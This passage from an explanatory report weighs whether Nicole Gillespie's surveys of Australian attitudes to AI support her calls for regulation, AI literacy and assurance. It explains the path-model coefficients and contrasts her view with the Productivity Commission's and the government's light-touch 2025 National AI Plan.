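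Gillespie and colleagues report that people with more AI training and knowledge also tend to use AI more and trust it more. This may mean that familiarity with AI doesn't make people more cautious about it, but it could also be that people who already trust AI choose to learn about it and use it.

What Australians understand by "AI" may also have changed. An Australian asked about AI in general in late 2022 might have pictured a robot or a navigation app, and two years later would more likely have thought of ChatGPT. Lower scores could then reflect opinions of a different technology. The surveys described healthcare AI to respondents before questioning them, so separate results for it would help to check this, but the published comparison combines all three uses. Following the same people as they take up AI would test the exposure explanation more directly. It would also bring the evidence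 up to date, since the latest answers are from January 2025.

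## What did Gillespie argue Australian policy should do, and does the evidence support it?

Since 2020 Gillespie has argued that Australia should strengthen its laws on AI, teach the public more about the technology and get organisations to show that they use it responsibly. Her surveys are good evidence that Australians want these changes, but much weaker evidence that they would make them trust AI more, because the surveys compare people's opinions instead of measuring what happens when a law changes or someone takes a course.

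### How her recommendations developed

In 2020, Lockey and colleagues called stronger regulation "a clear pathway" to greater trust and said that Australians expected the government and existing regulators to lead. The researchers also wanted governments and employers to share responsibility for raising AI literacy, and gave Finland's free online course, Elements of AI, as an example. They said organisations should adopt assurance mechanisms such as independent ethics reviews, codes of conduct and certification. Because 19% of Australians had high confidence in companies to regulate AI, compared with about 45% for universities and defence organisations, they suggested that business and government work with those institutions.

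In the 2023 report on the 2022 survey, the team added that governments should respond to the public's expectation of an independent regulator. That idea is less prominent in the 2025 report, where Gillespie and colleagues advise policymakers to look for gaps in current law, speed up enforceable regulation, coordinate internationally, tell people about their existing legal rights and pay for AI education, but don't list a dedicated regulator. A dedicated regulator was also the least popular of the five forms of regulation in the 2024 survey, although 64% of people across the 47 countries supported one.

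The 2025 recommendations focus more on workplaces, where many employees admitted to careless or hidden use of AI. Gillespie told O'Neill (2025), in *Australia's distrust in AI spurs calls for greater governance*, that people need to feel comfortable sharing how they use AI at work, and described AI literacy as "an important foundation" for building trust. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), she said people's mixed experiences were "fuelling a public mandate for stronger regulation and governance of AI".

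Both articles also report the views of KPMG executives, which are separate from Gillespie's. John Munnelly, KPMG Australia's chief digital officer, wanted industry and government to build on Australia's voluntary AI safety standards. David Rowlands, KPMG International's head of AI, said people want assurance over AI systems and linked this to the firm's "Trusted AI" approach for clients. In the articles, Gillespie mentions neither the voluntary standards nor KPMG's services.

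### What Australians said they wanted

| 2024 survey | Australia | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Say AI regulation is needed | 77% | 70% |
| Find current safeguards adequate | 30% | 43% |
| Know of any AI law or policy in their country | 10% | 17% |
| Would be more willing to trust AI with assurance mechanisms | 83% | 83% |

The survey supports Gillespie's claim of a public mandate for AI regulation, but not for any particular law. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% of Australian respondents wanted oversight by the government and existing regulators, 77% wanted government and industry to regulate together, and 76% wanted international laws. Respondents could agree with every option, so these figures don't show which one they preferred. Someone who wants better enforcement of privacy law and someone who wants a new AI act would both agree that regulation is needed.

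Fifty-six per cent of Australians disagreed that current safeguards were adequate, and 14% were neutral. Only one in ten knew of any Australian law or policy that applied to AI. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that this low awareness may partly explain the dissatisfaction, so they want governments to publicise existing protections as well as write new ones.

The 83% figure is also less informative than it looks. The researchers asked whether people would be more willing to trust an AI system if, for example, someone monitored its accuracy or a human could override it. It is easy to agree because these safeguards require nothing of the respondent, and people are often poor at predicting how they would react. Across all countries, the most popular measure was a right to opt out of having one's data used (86%), and the least popular was assurance by an independent third party (74%).

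### The 2020 model, step by step

The claim that better regulation would raise trust rests mainly on statistical models of the survey answers. Lockey and colleagues built the first model by applying path analysis, a method that estimates several relationships at once, to their 2020 sample of Australians.

They started with four beliefs that might predict trust:

| Belief | Coefficient |
|---|---|
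| Current laws and safeguards are enough to make AI use safe | .50 |
| AI's effects on society are uncertain and unpredictable | −.20 |
| AI will create more jobs than it eliminates | .17 |
| AI is familiar (the person understands it and has used it) | .13 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose two Australians have the same views on uncertainty and jobs and are equally familiar with AI, but one rates the adequacy of safeguards one standard deviation higher. With a coefficient of .50, that person's predicted trust is half a standard deviation higher. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the difference is three-quarters of a point. The coefficient does not mean that safeguards account for half of people's trust, or that better laws would win over half the population.

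The model then links trust to acceptance, with a coefficient of .44. Beliefs about safeguards affect acceptance only through trust in this model, so their link to acceptance is .50 × .44, or .22. The other three beliefs also have direct links to acceptance.

### The 2025 model

Gillespie and colleagues built a similar model from the 2024 survey, with four "pathways" to trust:

| Pathway | What it measures | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance |
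|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Perceived adequacy of safeguards, and confidence in governments, companies and other bodies to use AI in the public interest | .62 | .17 |
| Motivational | Expected benefits | .23 | .22 |
| Knowledge | AI literacy | .11 | .12 |
| Uncertainty | Concern about risks | −.08 | −.05 |

Trust again predicts acceptance, with a coefficient of .43. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes.

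The increase from .50 to .62 doesn't mean the law came to matter more to Australians. The 2025 model pools respondents from all 47 countries, and only about 2% of them were Australian. Its institutional pathway also covers more than the law, including confidence that technology companies will use AI in the public interest. That confidence is already a kind of trust in AI, so it is unsurprising that it predicts trust.

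Pooling the countries may also inflate the coefficients. People in India and Nigeria, for example, rated both safeguards and their trust in AI much higher than Australians did. Some of the .62 could therefore reflect differences between countries, including in how people use rating scales, rather than differences between trusting and distrustful Australians. The 2020 model avoids this problem and is better evidence about Australia, although it is older.

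Expected benefits also matter more in the 2025 model than the recommendations might suggest. The institutional pathway's total link to acceptance, direct plus indirect, is .17 + (.62 × .43), or about .44, compared with about .32 for expected benefits. Australians' acceptance of AI is especially low, and so are their expectations of its benefits. If the model holds for Australia, useful applications of AI could matter almost as much for acceptance as better safeguards.

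### Would better law raise trust?

Gillespie and colleagues warn in their methods notes that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred" from their data. Elsewhere in the report, however, they call the four pathways "drivers" and describe their "influence" on trust, which many readers will take to mean that the pathways cause trust.

The relationship could easily run the other way. People who already trust AI may assume that the law is working, especially if they don't know what the law is. Or a generally high opinion of government and business could lead people both to trust AI and to think it well regulated.

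The wording of the questions may also explain some of the correlation. One of the four statements about safeguards was that there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable with the use of" AI, and agreeing with this is close to saying that one trusts AI.

Even if confidence in the law does make people trust AI, passing a law may not give them that confidence. The European Union's AI Act, a comprehensive law, entered into force in August 2024. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in countries under the Act were no more likely than those in other advanced economies to think regulation was adequate, or even to know about it. They note that their fieldwork ended in mid-January 2025, before the Act's first obligations began on 2 February. This is a fair point, because people can't notice protections that don't yet apply. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the Act will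 work, but it does suggest that passing a law, even a well-publicised one, isn't enough to reassure people.

The 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024 allow another rough check. If views of safeguards drive trust, reliance should have fallen less in countries where those views improved. The correlation between the two changes, calculated from the published country averages, is about 0.3. This is in the expected direction but too weak to distinguish from chance with so few countries. It drops to about 0.06 without South Korea, where ratings of safeguards rose sharply and reliance held steady. In Japan, ratings of safeguards rose slightly, but reliance fell more than anywhere else.

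Most of the changes were small, so the check can't rule out an effect. Regulation may well raise trust, particularly if it prevents harms that people would otherwise experience or read about. But the surveys don't show that it will, or by how much. Surveying the same Australians before and after a new law took effect would give much better evidence.

### Would more training help?

The case for AI literacy has similar weaknesses, and the link to trust is weaker. Gillespie and colleagues point to Norway, where 42% of people had AI training, compared with 24% in Australia, and a majority were willing to trust AI. But Norwegians were also more likely to know of laws on AI (32% against 10%) and to think safeguards adequate (51% against 30%), and they had comparatively high confidence in their government's use of AI. Gillespie and colleagues list several of these differences as possible reasons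 for Norway's high trust, so the comparison can't show how much training contributes.

Training and faith in safeguards don't guarantee high trust. Half of Lithuanians had AI training, more than in Norway, and their average rating of safeguards was the same as Norway's, 4.3 out of 7. Yet their average trust score was only 3.7, almost as low as Australia's 3.6. One country can't disprove the models, because they describe differences between individual people.

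In the pooled data from 47 countries, people with AI training were almost twice as likely to trust AI as those without it. But both training and trust were higher in emerging economies, and people who already trust AI may be more likely to take a course. People with high incomes were also more likely than those with low incomes to have AI training (70% compared with 18%) and to want to learn more (92% compared with 42%). Part of the difference in trust therefore probably comes from who takes training rather than what they learn. Offering a course to randomly chosen people, and comparing their later trust with that of people who weren't offered it, would separate the two.

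There are good reasons to teach people about AI even if it doesn't raise trust. Lockey and colleagues argued that literacy helps people spot risks and take part in public debate. A successful course might even lower people's trust in a chatbot by showing them how often it makes mistakes.

### More trust, or better-founded trust?

In 2020, Gillespie and her co-authors presented Australians' ambivalence about AI mainly as a problem that could hold back its use and economic benefits. Their 2025 report still discusses ways to strengthen trust and acceptance, but they also warn against treating low trust in rich countries as a deficit. They call this low trust "appropriate rational caution", given the current state of regulation and people's limited knowledge of AI. For employees, they recommend "well-calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what a system can do and how risky the task is.

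Making AI systems safer is a better aim than encouraging Australians to trust them more. More than half of Australians who use AI at work have relied on its output without checking it, so encouraging more trust could do harm. A publicity campaign that raised the share of Australians willing to trust AI above 36% without making the systems any safer would leave people worse informed.

If the aim is well-founded trust, the case for regulation depends mostly on whether it prevents harm, and a law that does so would be worthwhile even if trust scores never rose. But the surveys can't show which laws prevent harm. They also can't show whether Australians' trust is well founded, because they don't compare it with the reliability of the AI systems people use.

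### What the Australian government did

During the 2024 survey, Australia was considering a law closer to what Gillespie wanted. In a proposals paper that year, the government suggested mandatory "guardrails", or binding safety requirements, for AI in high-risk settings.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, opposed this. Its interim report in August 2025 recommended pausing the guardrails and reviewing existing rules for gaps, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. The final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), recommended AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort", for harms that neither existing rules nor new rules covering all technologies can deal with.

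The Productivity Commission makes a serious case against heavy regulation of AI. Most of AI's harms, such as fraud, discrimination and invasion of privacy, are not new, and existing laws already cover many of them. Rules aimed at the harm instead of the technology can also last longer as AI changes. The Commission estimates that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's economic output over a decade, though it stresses the uncertainty, and it fears that heavy rules would put some of this at risk. It cites studies of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, including one that found the law had halved the number of new apps entering the market.

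The GDPR is a privacy law, however, so it is only indirect evidence about AI regulation, and those studies measure what the law cost businesses, not what people gained in privacy. The Productivity Commission also accepts that AI can make old harms, such as deepfakes, much easier to commit and more widespread. Relying on existing law will therefore work only if governments find and fill the gaps. The Productivity Commission and Gillespie both recommend reviewing current law for gaps, but they differ over how readily new AI laws should follow.

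The government sided with the Productivity Commission. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) keeps existing laws as the foundation for managing AI's risks. The law firm MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, calls this approach "light-touch", with no standalone AI act and no mandatory guardrails. The plan came out on 2 December, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, and the Commission's final report followed on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, so only the Commission's interim advice was public before the plan.

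The plan does include measures that resemble Gillespie's other recommendations. It promises training in generative AI for every public servant and describes ten community AI literacy hubs, run by the charity Good Things Australia with Telstra, Microsoft and LinkedIn. It offers businesses voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly and labelling AI-generated content. It also sets up an AI Safety Institute to test AI systems and advise regulators. Finally, it lists narrower legal work on privacy, healthcare and "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

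Like Gillespie, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources argues that Australia can't gain the economic benefits of AI if people don't trust it. This similarity isn't evidence that her surveys influenced the plan, because the argument was already common in government before her first survey. In their 2020 report, Lockey and colleagues quoted Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, making the same argument.

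IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that supporters welcomed the national AI plan's focus on innovation, while legal and academic critics said existing law was inadequate for risks such as automated decision-making. Australians' survey answers don't clearly favour either side. Most wanted existing regulators to oversee AI, which the plan provides for, but most also thought current safeguards were inadequate, and the plan largely keeps those safeguards.

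By March 2026, the government had dropped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts, and the AI Safety Institute was still recruiting staff, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*.
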